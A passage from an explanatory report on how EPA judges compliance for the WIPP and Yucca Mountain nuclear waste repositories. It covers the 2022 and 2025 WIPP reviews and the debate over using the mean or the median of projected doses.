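Cuttings and cavings account for most of the release at a probability of 0.1, and direct brine releases for most of it at 0.001. Spallings and releases through the Culebra add little. Travel through the Culebra is slow. DOE's median travel time from the original panels to the boundary is about 5,200 years if mining has disturbed the whole area, and about 22,000 years if mining stays outside the boundary.

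A drill that hits waste brings some of it up whatever the pressure, and hits are common in these models. DOE's 2019 assessment assumed 99 deep boreholes per square kilometre over 10,000 years. The waste rooms are about 13 feet high and have a total volume of 438,000 cubic metres, so they cover roughly 0.11 square kilometres, and about 11 boreholes hit them in an average future. The total from these small releases does not vary much from one future to the next, and depends mainly on how many holes people drill and how radioactive the waste is.

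A large brine release happens only if several things go wrong together. Corroding steel drums give off hydrogen, which raises the pressure, but the corrosion also uses up brine. The largest releases happen in futures where a borehole has passed through the waste into the Castile Formation below, and pressurised brine from there has flooded the rooms. How much plutonium and americium the brine carries depends on their solubility, so the release at a probability of 0.001 is much more sensitive to chemistry than the release at 0.1.

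The release at a probability of 0.001 is also harder to estimate than the release at 0.1. DOE runs three batches of 100 input sets, with 10,000 futures for each set, for a total of three million futures. About 300,000 futures exceed the release at 0.1, but only about 3,000 exceed the release at 0.001, and those tend to come from the input sets with the least favourable chemistry and pressure. In the 2019 assessment, the upper confidence bound is 10 percent above the mean at 0.1 and 28 percent above it at 0.001.

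### What EPA changed in 2022

EPA checks the effect of disputed inputs by running DOE's computer codes itself with different values. In its 2022 review, it changed one input at a time and then several together.

One dispute was about how drilling crews seal the holes they abandon. The models assume that nothing escapes through a hole with a continuous plug. DOE put the chance of such a plug at 4 percent in its 2014 application and 40 percent in 2019, which lowered the calculated releases considerably. It got the higher figure by counting only boreholes in the potash district around WIPP, where the rules call for continuous plugs. EPA found that regulators often waive this requirement, and that about 60 percent of the holes plugged in the district since 1988 lacked a continuous plug. WIPP is in a part of the district without economically useful potash, so a hole there would probably qualify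 for a waiver. EPA reran the assessment with the older method, and WIPP still complied.

The other main disputes were about chemistry. Plutonium can exist in brine as plutonium(III) or the less soluble plutonium(IV), and DOE assumed that each was equally likely to prevail. EPA had questioned this in its 2017 decision, and by 2022 it thought the evidence overwhelmingly favoured plutonium(III). It also found errors in DOE's chemical database that made americium and plutonium(III) look roughly ten times less soluble than they should, and it thought DOE had underestimated how much material would travel on colloids, tiny particles, including microbes, that float in the brine.

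Correcting the solubility figures alone raised the mean releases about 1.6-fold, but only at low probabilities. At high probabilities, most of the release comes from cuttings and does not depend on solubility. With all its changes, including the one to the plugs, EPA calculated releases of 0.1669 at probability 0.1 and 1.766 at 0.001, both about 2.4 times DOE's figures.

Some of DOE's assumptions raised the result instead. After an accident in 2014, DOE abandoned Panel 9 with no waste in it. The 2019 assessment treated the panel as full and the empty tunnels nearby as open to gas and brine for 10,000 years, although salt should close them. EPA called this physically unrealistic but accepted it because alternative models in which the tunnels closed gave lower releases. DOE's mean is therefore partly a deliberate overestimate, which makes it harder to say how far the true average lies from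 the limit.

### The request for two more panels

The 2014 accident also led to the most recent test of the rule. In February of that year, a drum from Los Alamos National Laboratory overheated in a chemical reaction and contaminated the southern end of the repository. DOE stopped disposal for almost three years. It lost the use of Panel 9 and part of Panel 7, and had already left some of Panel 1 empty because the ground there had become unstable. DOE calculated that it needed 1.7 panels to replace the lost space, and on 12 March 2024 it asked EPA to approve two, Panels 11 and 12.

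DOE's supporting assessment covered 19 panels: the ten original ones, the two replacements, and seven more that DOE expected to need later. DOE included them all because EPA had asked in 2021 for information on the repository as it would be at closure. EPA has since acknowledged that it may not have made clear that it wanted this in addition to an analysis of the two replacement panels.

EPA tried to infer the effect of the two new panels from the 19-panel results but decided it could not. On 26 November 2024 it asked DOE for a 12-panel analysis so that it could verify the effect numerically (Peake, 2024, *Twelve-panel PA sensitivity study for EPA's review of the Waste Isolation Pilot*). DOE sent the analysis on 20 February 2025.

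Releases were slightly lower for 12 panels than for ten. Drilling is more likely to hit a larger repository, but DOE assumed the same total amount of waste, so each hit brings up less. The two extra panels increase the volume of the rooms by 21 percent and reduce the share filled with waste from 38.5 to 31.8 percent, and the two effects almost exactly cancel. EPA agreed that the differences were minor and said they could have been expected.

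EPA's objection was that DOE had reused the 2019 inputs, including the chemistry that EPA had rejected. It therefore reran the 12-panel analysis with its own 2022 chemistry and three further changes:

- It raised the drilling rate from 99 to 153.4 boreholes per square kilometre, which is more than triple the rate in the 1996 application. DOE's old method had counted every well of unknown depth as shallow until the paperwork arrived. The new one counts a share of them as deep.
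- It reduced the amount of steel surface per cubic metre by 10 percent, because DOE had not adjusted it for the larger repository.
- It put the chance of a continuous plug at 36 percent, using data from the nine townships around WIPP. DOE had proposed this area after EPA objected to the potash district. The result was close to the 40 percent that EPA had criticised.

The rerun gave releases of 0.2588 at probability 0.1 and 1.967 at 0.001. The release at 0.1 was 55 percent higher than in EPA's 2022 run, matching the rise in the drilling rate, while the release at 0.001 was only 11 percent higher. The exact match is probably partly luck, because other inputs changed too, but it is consistent with the release at 0.1 depending largely on how many holes people drill.

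EPA approved the two panels on 31 July 2025 based on DOE's analysis and its own rerun. It said it did not accept the 2019 assessment alone as an adequate baseline.

### The objections

EPA received 34 written comments, which EPA (2025) answered in a separate document.

Many commenters wanted a formal rulemaking, which the rules require if a change departs "significantly" from the most recent application. They had good reason to expect one, because EPA staff had written in an April 2021 letter that new panels in undeveloped areas "likely would depart significantly" from the application and would probably need a rulemaking. EPA replied that its staff had relied on the information available at the time and had not known that DOE already had survey data for the area. It also argued that the new panels only replaced lost space, that the decision was the Administrator's to make, and that a comment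 period of more than nine months had given the public a comparable say. The 2021 letter was explicit, but the numbers support EPA's view that the two panels change the releases very little.

Other comments concerned DOE's plan to dilute surplus plutonium from nuclear weapons and bury it at WIPP. Some commenters argued that this was not transuranic waste in the sense Congress intended. One warned that concentrated plutonium could start a nuclear chain reaction long after the 10,000 years that the rule covers. EPA answered that DOE had classified the material as transuranic waste, that the 12 panels would hold only a limited amount of it, and that most would go into later panels needing separate approval. It responded to the chain reaction warning only by saying that it was not amending its regulations, which is procedurally correct but leaves the technical question open.

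One commenter said that DOE did not know enough about brine pockets beneath the new panels, which matter because brine from below causes the largest releases. EPA answered that a 1987 electromagnetic survey already covered the area, though it expects DOE to collect new data before building further west. The same commenter warned that brine injected by oil companies could reach the waste. In 2018, brine came up an old plugged borehole more than eight miles from the site boundary, possibly because of hydraulic fracturing nearby. EPA reviewed the incident and still considered such a threat to WIPP highly unlikely.

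Commenters also asked EPA to allow for human error. One noted that the drum that failed in 2014 released far more plutonium and americium than DOE had considered possible in its safety analysis. EPA treated this as an operational issue, which New Mexico oversees, whereas EPA's own assessment starts when the repository closes. But mistakes about what is in the drums would remain after closure, and for these EPA relied on its inspections of how DOE characterises the waste.

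### How much the margin is worth

EPA's changes to the inputs moved the result far outside DOE's confidence interval. DOE's 12-panel analysis gave a release of 0.0610 at probability 0.1, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.0564 to 0.0680. With EPA's inputs, the release at the same probability was 0.2588, nearly four times the top of that interval. The interval covers only sampling error, so it greatly understates the full uncertainty.

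The wide margin allowed EPA to approve the panels without first settling every argument about plutonium chemistry, because the plant passed even with the values that EPA preferred. The margin also shows roughly how wrong the drilling rate would have to be for the plant to fail. If the release at 0.1 kept rising in proportion to the rate, and nothing else changed, it would reach the limit at about 590 deep boreholes per square kilometre, almost four times the present figure. That isn't impossible, given that the rate has more than tripled since 1996.

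The margin offers much less protection against errors that all the runs share. EPA's reruns change the inputs but use DOE's codes and DOE's picture of how the repository works. For example, wherever the first borehole hits, the models use the conditions in Panel 5. EPA considers this cautious because Panel 5 has no closures to hold back gas and brine. Independent reviewers accepted the approach for a larger repository in 2021, on the assumption that the waste and salt in the new panels would not differ much from those in the old ones. If that assumption is wrong, DOE's 12-panel analysis and EPA's rerun share the error, and their agreement on compliance would not reveal it.

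### Where WIPP stands in 2026

The 2022 decision is the latest recertification. In 2023, EPA agreed to a later date for DOE's next application so that DOE could do more experiments, and expected the application by 26 November 2026. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *LANL ACRSP Parameter Recommendations for the CRA-2026 Performance Assessment* (2025) proposes solubility and colloid values for that application.

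The plutonium dispute is not settled. According to EPA's *WIPP News*, the agency continues to reject data from experiments with plutonium and magnetite, an iron mineral, because the experiments do not match the conditions DOE's own model assumes. It may accept newer experiments with iron metal if Los Alamos can answer its questions about them.

DOE's *Supplement Analysis for the Proposed Action to Excavate and Use Additional Disposal Panels* (August 2026) describes plans for seven more panels and operation until about 2083. It also reports a new run with mean releases below both limits, although DOE did not perform it as a compliance calculation.

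## Why did EPA propose a median for Yucca Mountain and then return to the mean?

EPA proposed the median in 2005 because it did not trust the highest doses that DOE's models would project over a million years. It returned to the mean in 2008 because the National Academy of Sciences (NAS) had recommended the mean, and Congress had told EPA to follow the Academy's advice. This legal requirement decided the choice, so EPA never had to say whether its statistical argument for the median was wrong.

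### The Academy's advice in 1995

In the Energy Policy Act of 1992, Congress told EPA to write standards for Yucca Mountain alone. It also told EPA to commission a study from the Academy, a body of scientists that advises the government, and to make the standards "based upon and consistent with" its findings and recommendations. The Academy's panel reported on 1 August 1995.

The panel advised EPA to judge the repository at the time of peak risk within the period when the geology would remain stable, which it put at around a million years. It did not recommend a level of acceptable risk, because it considered that a question of policy. It did recommend "that the mean values of calculations be the basis for comparison" with its proposed standards (p. 123).

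The panel gave no reasons for that sentence. It appears in the report's last section, which compares the panel's advice with EPA's general repository rule, which covers WIPP. Elsewhere the panel defined risk using the "expected value", normally the arithmetic mean.

One panel member disagreed, according to a 2006 EPA draft rule. This member thought the mean did not capture the uncertainty over such long periods, and wanted 95 percent of the projected doses to fall within a set range.

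### The 2001 rule and the court ruling

In 1999 EPA proposed to compare the mean or median dose, whichever was higher, with the Yucca Mountain limit. WIPP's dose test in effect works the same way. EPA then concluded that the mean would always be higher than the median over 10,000 years, so the 2001 rule specified the mean. The limit was 15 mrem a year and applied for 10,000 years.

EPA had already warned in 2001 that a few very high doses could pull the mean up, and that regulators might then interpret it "too restrictively". But at the time it decided that the mean was still appropriate for Yucca Mountain.

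Nevada, the Natural Resources Defense Council and other groups sued. On 9 July 2004 the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit struck down the 10,000-year cut-off, because EPA had not followed the Academy's advice to judge the repository at the time of peak risk. The court also struck down the NRC's matching cut-off, but it left the mean in place. In a remark that mattered later, the judges wrote that the case might have been very different if EPA had started from the Academy's recommendation and then adjusted it for policy reasons the Academy had not considered.

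EPA then took four years to settle on a replacement. In every version, the limit for the first 10,000 years stayed at 15 mrem a year, judged on the mean. Only the later period changed:

| Version | Limit after 10,000 years | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 rule | None | – |
| August 2005 proposal | 350 mrem/yr | Median |
| December 2006 draft, never issued | 350 mrem/yr | Mean, or the 75th percentile if that is lower |
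| October 2008 rule | 100 mrem/yr | Mean |

### EPA's case for the median

In its 2005 proposal, EPA argued that a limit of 15 mrem a year would imply far more precision than anyone can achieve over hundreds of thousands of years. It based its proposed limit of 350 mrem on the approximate extra natural radiation a resident of Amargosa Valley would receive each year after moving to Colorado. It also considered 100 mrem, a common international limit for the public's exposure to most artificial sources combined, and 200 mrem, roughly the difference between the average natural dose in Nevada and the average in the 32 states where it is higher.

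EPA proposed the median because it wanted a measure of "central tendency", meaning one that shows where the middle of the results lies and is not moved far by a few extreme results.

The further analysts project toward a million years, the less they know about how the site will change. They fill the gaps with cautious assumptions that overstate the dose, to avoid being accused of optimism. EPA accepted that some of this caution was unavoidable.

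The calculation multiplies many steps together, so cautious assumptions compound. If five steps each overstate the dose by a factor of two, the final dose is 32 times too high. Some of the runs with the highest doses could therefore represent physically very improbable situations, and over such long periods it becomes harder to say how improbable they are. EPA pointed out that someone can always propose a scenario with a large release.

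EPA thought the doubtful runs with very high results should have some influence on the decision, but that the arithmetic mean gave them so much weight that they dominated the result. The median would also reflect the very low results, which EPA did not want analysts to ignore.

EPA kept the mean for the first 10,000 years. It expected fewer very high doses in that period, and it wanted to judge Yucca Mountain by the same test as WIPP.

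EPA's most striking evidence was that DOE's own mean dose was above the 95th percentile at some times when a volcano or a drill had disrupted the repository early. EPA did not see how a number higher than 95 percent of the results could represent the middle of them.

### How a mean can exceed the 95th percentile

Take 100 runs. In 97 of them the dose is 1 mrem, and in the other three it is 1,000 mrem.

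mean = (97 × 1 + 3 × 1,000) ÷ 100 = 30.97

The lowest 97 of the 100 results are all 1 mrem, so the 95th percentile is 1 mrem. The mean is about 31 mrem, although no run gives a dose near that. The other three runs account for 3,000 of the 3,097 mrem total.

A rare, damaging event produces this pattern. Few runs include an early volcanic eruption, so it barely affects the percentiles, but the doses in those runs are high enough to largely determine the average.

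EPA was right that the median, 1, describes a typical run well and that the mean, 31, does not. But EPA's own standards assume that harm rises in proportion to dose, and under that assumption the mean measures the exposed person's risk.

So the argument depends on whether the three runs are believable. The mean should reflect them if they come from a real volcanic hazard, but it is misleading if they come from absurd combinations of cautious inputs. A regulator cannot determine which is true from a high percentile.

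### Why EPA rejected the geometric mean

EPA considered one other measure, the geometric mean. For n doses, this is the nth root of their product:

geometric mean = ⁿ√(x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ)

The geometric mean can also be calculated by averaging the logarithms of the doses and converting the average back. EPA had good reason to consider it because DOE's results had a long tail of high doses, spanned several powers of ten and came from multiplying many factors together. Results like that often follow a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values form a bell curve. In a log-normal distribution, the geometric mean equals the median, and high values affect it much less than they affect the arithmetic mean.

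Very low doses can distort the geometric mean. If the waste packages stay intact for a million years in some runs, the calculated dose may be something like 10⁻²⁰ mrem, which is effectively zero but has a logarithm of −20. Suppose nine runs give 10 mrem and a tenth gives 10⁻²⁰. The logarithms are nine 1s and one −20, which average −1.1, so the geometric mean is 10⁻¹·¹, or about 0.08 mrem. Without the tenth run, it would be 10 mrem. To bring it back to 10, an eleventh run would have to give 10²² mrem, a dose no repository could produce.

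Runs with a dose of exactly zero are a bigger problem, because zero has no logarithm. Analysts would have to drop those runs, set an arbitrary floor or make up a value. EPA objected that dropping the lowest results would discard evidence that the repository might work well. It also could not be certain that DOE's future results would be log-normal.

The median avoids these calculations. EPA added that the median would equal the arithmetic mean if the results followed a bell curve and the geometric mean if they were log-normal, so it would be a measure of the middle whatever the shape of the distribution. This is a good reason to use the median to measure the middle, but it does not show that a safety limit should apply there.

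DOE thought EPA had rejected the geometric mean too easily. In its comments on the proposal, DOE called the geometric mean the statistically correct measure for log-normal results and said analysts could handle zeros in several ways. It still supported the median as a reasonable substitute.

David Kocher, another commenter, asked what would happen if 51 percent of the runs gave a dose of zero or nearly zero. The median would also be zero or nearly zero, however large the doses in the other 49 percent. EPA had rejected the geometric mean partly because runs with no real dose could control it, and the median has the same problem in Kocher's example.

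### The peer reviewers' complaint about the mean

EPA also cited a 2002 joint review of DOE's performance assessment by the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The reviewers found that DOE had mixed deliberately cautious values with genuine probability ranges in its calculation, then reported the mean, median and percentiles of the results. They wrote that the reported mean was "not the true mean in a statistical sense", yet DOE had presented it as the expected dose without qualification. DOE had also given exact figures for the far future, which the reviewers said "stretches credibility".

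The complaint is fair, but it applies to the median too. If a cautious assumption doubles the dose in every run, both the mean and the median double. The median helps only where caution raises only the top of a range. Suppose an input is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, and analysts raise the 3 to 30 to be safe. The mean rises from 2 to 11 and the median stays at 2, as it would even if 30 were the correct value.

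The reviewers asked DOE to make clear that its figure was an indicator chosen to show compliance, and to report a best estimate as well, but they did not ask for a different statistic. They also suggested running a realistic model with probabilities and presenting cautious calculations separately, so that readers could tell the two apart.

Regulators in France and Belgium had proposed another way to keep doubtful results from deciding compliance. They would compare the dose from the likely course of events directly with the limit and judge unlikely developments case by case. DOE instead combined likely and unlikely developments into one distribution, and EPA did not ask it to separate them.

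### The case against the median

Most commenters on the choice of statistic opposed the median. The State of Nevada (2005) called it "statistical gerrymandering" and said that EPA had fitted the standard to DOE's projections so that the repository would pass. From the spread in those projections, Nevada calculated that a limit of 350 mrem on the median was equivalent to about 1,000 mrem on the mean, nearly 70 times the limit for the first 10,000 years.

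Nevada also made a statistical argument, which EPA's *Response to Comments* (2008) reproduces. DOE's method makes every run equally likely, so an improbable event already has little weight in the mean because it appears in few runs. Giving those runs less weight because their doses are high discounts them a second time, even though nobody has shown that those runs are wrong.

Nevada illustrated what a median test can miss with an example of 300 runs. In 151 of them the dose is below 350 mrem, and in the other 149 the repository kills everyone living nearby. The repository would pass because the median dose is below the limit. Nevada added that nobody would criticise levee builders for planning for storms rather than sunny days.

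The Nuclear Information and Resource Service (NIRS), which campaigns against nuclear power, made the same point about the upper half of the results. Kamps (2005), in *Public Comments on the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's Draft Revisions*, objected that a median disregards very high doses "no matter how high they are".

A limit on the mean restricts the upper half of the runs. Doses cannot be negative, so if the mean is at most 350 mrem, no more than a tenth of the runs can reach 3,500 mrem and no more than a hundredth can reach 35,000. With 300 runs, no single run can exceed 300 × 350, or 105,000 mrem. A limit on the median sets no such bounds, because almost half of the runs could exceed it by any amount.

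Some opponents overstated the danger. Kamps wrote that large numbers of people would get doses far above 350 mrem, and described the 95th percentile as the dose to the most exposed 5 percent of people. But each run is a possible future for the same hypothetical person, so a 95th percentile of 2,000 mrem means that this person has a 5 percent chance of a higher dose. The Institute for Energy and Environmental Research, which also opposed the median, explained that the results do not directly represent shares of the population. It preferred a limit on the 95th or 99th percentile.

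The institute also challenged EPA's best example, in which DOE's mean had exceeded the 95th percentile. That happened only at certain times after early disruptions, whereas EPA wanted to use the median for the peak dose, which comes much later. The main causes of the peak are slow corrosion and the movement of water, which affect the results generally and not just a few unlucky runs. At the peak, DOE's 95th percentile was more than four times its mean.

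### Should more uncertainty make the test harder to pass?

Kocher objected mainly that the median ignores uncertainty. He thought the number a regulator compares with a limit should rise as analysts become less certain, but the median does not necessarily do so.

He illustrated this with a log-normal distribution. Let σ be the standard deviation of the natural logarithms of the doses, which measures how uncertain they are. Then:

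mean ÷ median = e^(σ²/2)

95th percentile ÷ 5th percentile = e^(3.29σ)

Choosing a ratio for the second line gives σ, and σ gives the first line:

| 95th percentile ÷ 5th percentile | σ | Mean ÷ median |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 2.8 | 50 |

Kocher used the last two rows. If the doses span a factor of 1,000, switching from the mean to the median relaxes the limit about ninefold. EPA was also raising the limit from 15 to 350 mrem, a factor of 23, so the total relaxation would be about 200-fold. If the doses span a factor of 10,000, it would be more than 1,000-fold. DOE's mean at the peak was only about three times its median, so Kocher's figures illustrate the principle but overstate the effect for Yucca Mountain.

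The principle is a serious problem for EPA's case. EPA cited growing uncertainty as its reason for using the median, but under a median test DOE could know far less about the mountain and still comply just as easily.

DOE responded to this kind of objection by arguing that the highest doses come from runs in which many inputs fall at the extreme ends of their ranges, and analysts are usually least sure about those ends. A statistic that depends on those runs, such as the mean, is therefore less certain than the median. In DOE's example, one run projects 1,000 mrem a year and another projects 0.001. Both are equally likely to be right, but the first has nearly a million times as much influence on the mean.

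DOE was right that the mean is harder to estimate precisely than the median, as it is at WIPP's limit of one chance in 1,000. But the million-to-one ratio is not in itself a distortion, because EPA assumes that harm is proportional to dose, which makes 1,000 mrem a million times as harmful as 0.001 mrem. A doubtful result should be examined, and Kocher noted that the NRC could check whether the highest projected doses were reasonable. Kocher also said that EPA should not try to solve that problem in advance by regulation.

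The median can also make rare events irrelevant. Another commenter pointed out that an event that occurs in fewer than half of the runs cannot control the median, although EPA required DOE to model events with as little as a 1 percent chance of happening in a million years.

### What EPA said about page 123

In the 2005 proposal, EPA wrote that the Academy "did not speak explicitly to any particular performance measure" for judging compliance and had left that decision to EPA. It said the panel had used the term "expected value" without defining it statistically. It also quoted the panel's wish for a standard that would not rule out a good site "because of highly improbable events".

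EPA did not mention page 123, where the panel explicitly recommends the mean in its report. Nevada quoted that sentence and said EPA's statement was false. At least four other commenters also cited the recommendation.

The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, and DOE both supported the median. The Institute acknowledged that the Academy had recommended the mean but argued that EPA could still choose the median as a matter of policy. DOE argued that the recommendation was a policy suggestion, not a technical finding, because the Academy's panel had given no technical reasons for it and had been discussing a rule that covered only 10,000 years.

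DOE had a point about the missing reasons, since the panel did not discuss how skewed the results might be after hundreds of thousands of years. But the Act covers the Academy's recommendations as well as its findings, and the panel's sentence about the mean begins with "We recommend". Using the mean also fits the rest of the panel's advice, which defined risk by the expected value.

### The capped mean of 2006

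Before returning to the mean, EPA tried a compromise. On 13 December 2006 it sent a draft of the final rule to the White House Office of Management and Budget, which reviews major regulations. The draft kept the limit of 350 mrem but had the NRC use the mean or the 75th percentile, whichever was lower, instead of the median.

In the example of 97 runs at 1 mrem and three at 1,000, the 75th percentile is 1 mrem, so the NRC would have compared 1 mrem, rather than the mean of 31, with the limit.

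EPA explained that the word "recommend" on page 123, together with the 2004 ruling, had made the median less attractive. It would now start with the mean, as the Academy advised, and then adjust it for policy reasons, an approach the judges had said might have made a difference. EPA also cited Robert Fri, the former chair of the Academy's panel, who told a Senate committee in March 2006 that EPA had considerable discretion over policy matters outside the panel's study. Fri was talking about the higher dose limit, so EPA had to argue that the same reasoning covered the choice of statistic.

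EPA defended the cap by comparing projected doses with house prices, which people usually summarize with the median because a few mansions can make the average misleading. The median is useful to a buyer who wants to know what an ordinary house costs. But a regulator limiting risk is closer to an insurer, who needs the average because they have to pay for every house that burns down.

EPA said it knew of no agreed point at which a distribution becomes too skewed to use the mean, and called the choice of the 75th percentile a policy decision. The cap would not have affected DOE's most recent published projection, because the mean at the peak was at about the 70th percentile.

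EPA also considered a trimmed mean, which leaves out a set share of the highest and lowest results before averaging the rest. It rejected the trimmed mean because it had no clear basis for deciding where to cut. EPA wrote that every run is an equally likely picture of how the repository will behave and contains information that analysts should not throw away. Nevada had made the same argument against the median.

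EPA thought the capped mean was different because the calculation would still use every run. The difference is small in practice, because whenever the cap applied, the NRC would use the 75th percentile regardless of how high the top quarter of the doses went.

### What EPA did and did not concede in 2008

EPA issued the final rule on 30 September 2008 and published it on 15 October. The Congressional Research Service's *EPA's Final Health and Safety Standard for Yucca Mountain* describes it as the first federal attempt to regulate health effects as much as a million years ahead. The rule lowered the limit for the period after 10,000 years from the proposed 350 mrem to 100 mrem. It also dropped the cap and required the NRC to use the arithmetic mean throughout, "without conditions or restrictions". Nevada calculated that 350 mrem on the median was equivalent to about 1,000 mrem on the mean,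 which would make the final limit about ten times stricter than the proposed one.

EPA explained its return to the mean in only a few sentences. It said the mean was straightforward and clearly consistent with the Academy's recommendation, and this time it quoted page 123 of the Academy's report in full.

EPA conceded little in the longer document that answers the public comments. It agreed with Nevada and others that the mean was consistent with the wording of the Academy's report. It described the argument that a median could also be consistent, but declined to adopt it because the Act required the standards to follow the Academy's recommendations. It did not say its 2005 account of the report had been wrong, only that it had changed its approach after further considering the comments and the report.

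EPA acknowledged that commenters had raised "substantive issues" about the geometric mean and the median, but said the technical arguments did "not require response" because it had now adopted the mean. It therefore did not answer Kocher's calculation, Nevada's example of 300 runs or DOE's point about the unreliable ends of the ranges.

EPA did not withdraw its argument for the median when it returned to the mean. In its answers on the choice of statistic, it never said that the highest runs were credible or that a median would have left people unprotected. In reply to a separate comment, it repeated that extreme values affect the mean more than the median.

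EPA left the problem of doubtful high doses to the NRC. It said that, under the principle of reasonable expectation, the NRC should check that DOE's data and assumptions are neither too cautious nor too optimistic. Kocher had proposed much the same in 2005 as a reason for keeping the mean.

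## Would the choice between mean and median have changed the verdict on Yucca Mountain?

The choice between mean and median could have changed the verdict on the doses DOE projected in 2000, and perhaps in 2002, but not on those in its 2008 licence application. By then DOE's projected mean dose had fallen about 250-fold, and the repository would have met every version of the limit with either statistic.

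### The projection that passed on the median and failed on the mean

In his 2005 comments for NIRS, Kamps reported that DOE's assessment for the 2002 site recommendation had a peak mean of about 600 mrem a year and a median of about 200. EPA had just proposed a limit of 350, which fell between the two. Kamps called the median limit a "transparent attempt" to keep the site licensable.

Rechard's *Changes in Dose Performance Measures as Modeling Progressed* gives a somewhat lower peak mean of 490 mrem, 270,000 years after closure. Rechard works at Sandia National Laboratories, which did much of DOE's modelling. The two means may come from different runs, because a revision of DOE's *Total System Performance Assessment for the Site Recommendation* (2000) updated the climate in its million-year runs. Both means are above 350 mrem. Rechard gives no median, so the median of 200 mrem depends on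 Kamps.

When DOE wrote this assessment, the dose limit applied for only 10,000 years, not a million. The projected mean dose over that period was at most about 0.15 mrem, a hundredth of the limit. Very cautious assumptions about what happened later did not affect compliance until the court struck down the 10,000-year cut-off.

### Filling in the rest of the distribution

A mean of 600 and a median of 200 are enough to work out a whole distribution, if the doses are log-normal. Kocher's formula for the ratio of the mean to the median then gives σ, the measure of spread:

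e^(σ²/2) = 600 ÷ 200 = 3

σ = √(2 × ln 3) ≈ 1.48

The mean of a log-normal distribution is σ/2 standard deviations above the middle of the bell curve. Here that is 0.74, which puts the mean at about the 77th percentile. The 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the middle:

95th percentile = 200 × e^(1.645 × 1.48) ≈ 2,300 mrem

About 35 percent of the runs would exceed 350 mrem, although the median is well below it. If the mean is instead Rechard's 490 mrem and the median stays the same, σ is 1.34, the mean is at the 75th percentile, and the 95th percentile is about 1,800 mrem.

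Kamps wrote that a median of 350 would mean doses of 2,000 for the top 5 percent. The 2,000 figure fits a median of 200. If the median were at the limit of 350 and the spread stayed the same, the 95th percentile would be about 4,000.

DOE's real results only partly follow this shape. DOE's *Environmental Consequences of Long-Term Repository Performance*, a chapter of its 2002 environmental impact statement, gives a peak mean of 150 mrem at 480,000 years and a peak 95th percentile of 620 at 410,000 years. Since the mean was never above 150, the 95th percentile was at least 4.1 times the mean at 410,000 years. In a log-normal distribution, the ratio is:

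95th percentile ÷ mean = e^(1.645σ − σ²/2)

The ratio of the 95th percentile to the mean of a log-normal distribution is at most 3.87, which it reaches when σ is 1.645, so no log-normal distribution can match the 2002 results, which had more weight in the upper tail.

Some of the means in that chapter were above the 95th percentile. A log-normal distribution has a mean that high only if σ is above 3.29, which would make the mean more than 200 times the median. A few runs with very high doses are a more likely cause. EPA's 2006 draft put the mean of DOE's latest published projection at the 70th percentile, where a log-normal mean would be only about 1.7 times the median.

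### Four projections against three limits

The table compares DOE's successive projections for the period after 10,000 years with the three versions of the limit, in mrem a year.

| Assessment | Peak mean | Median | 2005 proposal: median, 350 | 2006 draft: lower of mean and 75th percentile, 350 | 2008 rule: mean, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viability assessment, 1998 | 40 | at most 80 | passes | passes | passes |
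| Site recommendation, 2000 | 490 (Rechard) or 600 (Kamps) | about 200 (Kamps) | passes | fails | fails |
| Environmental impact statement, 2002 | 150 | at most 300 | passes | passes | fails |
| Licence application, 2008 | 2.0 | about 0.9 | passes | passes | passes |

The upper bounds on the median hold for any distribution shape, because doses cannot be negative and so their median is at most twice their mean. The verdict on the 2000 projection under the 2006 draft depends on assuming a log-normal distribution, which gives a 75th percentile of about 490 to 540. The 1998 figure leaves out volcanoes and most other disruptions.

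Only the 2000 projection would have met a limit of 350 millirem a year under EPA's proposed median but exceeded it under the mean. It would probably also have exceeded the limit under the capped mean that EPA drafted in 2006.

The choice of statistic might also have decided whether the 2002 projection complied if EPA had kept the median and lowered the limit to 100. The mean of 150 is over that limit, but the median was probably under it, because with results this skewed the mean is likely to be more than 1.5 times the median.

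These comparisons are slightly unfair to the older projections, because the final rule also changed how DOE must convert radioactive intake into dose. DOE estimated in 2002 that the newer conversion factors would lower its peak doses about fourfold. The 2002 mean would then be about 38 mrem, which passes. If the same correction holds for the 2000 projection, its mean would be 120 to 150 mrem, still somewhat over the limit. Its median would be about 50.

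### The projections in the licence application

DOE applied before EPA issued its final rule, so the safety analysis report in DOE's application, *Yucca Mountain Repository SAR*, followed the 2005 proposal and used the median for the later period.

DOE drew 300 sets of values for the uncertain inputs. For each set, it calculated a curve of dose over time, averaged over the chance events that might happen. For earthquakes in the first 10,000 years, for example, it calculated 30 dose histories, one for each pairing of six possible dates with five sizes of damaged area, and combined them into one. The mean and the median of the 300 doses at each date give two summary curves, and DOE compared the highest point on the relevant one with the limit.

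Doing the calculation in this order largely answers the objection that the median ignores any event that happens in fewer than half the runs. All 300 curves include rare events such as volcanic eruptions, weighted by their probability, so the median includes them too. It plays down only the least favourable values of the unknown inputs. It does this less for earthquakes, because DOE used the average of the experts' estimates of how often strong shaking occurs, which typically lies above the 80th percentile of those estimates.

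Vandenbosch and Vandenbosch put the highest mean dose in the first 10,000 years at about 0.25 mrem. Because doses can't be negative, the median can't exceed twice the mean, so it was at most about 0.5 mrem in that period. For the later period, Rechard gives a peak mean of 2.0 mrem at one million years, with a 5th percentile of 0.1 and a 95th of 8.3.

DOE's public account of the application muddles the later figure. On an archived web page, DOE put the "mean peak" dose after 10,000 years at less than one millirem, which conflicts with 2.0. It may have been quoting the median, since that was the statistic it was using for the period. The percentiles support this. A log-normal distribution with a 5th percentile of 0.1 and a 95th of 8.3 has these values:

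median = √(0.1 × 8.3) ≈ 0.91

σ = ln(8.3 ÷ 0.1) ÷ 3.29 ≈ 1.34

mean = 0.91 × e^(1.34²/2) ≈ 2.2

The calculated mean is close to the reported 2.0, so a median of about 0.9 is a reasonable estimate. Both numbers are a small fraction of any limit EPA considered. The mean would even meet Switzerland's limit of 10 mrem a year. Clark (2009), in *The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's Public Health and Safety Standards*, describes this as the only other national dose limit that applied for as long as a million years.

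### The peak of the mean and the mean of the peaks

Another statistical choice in the rule got much less attention than the one between mean and median. DOE averages the 300 curves and then finds the highest point of the average. It could instead find the highest point of each curve and then average those.

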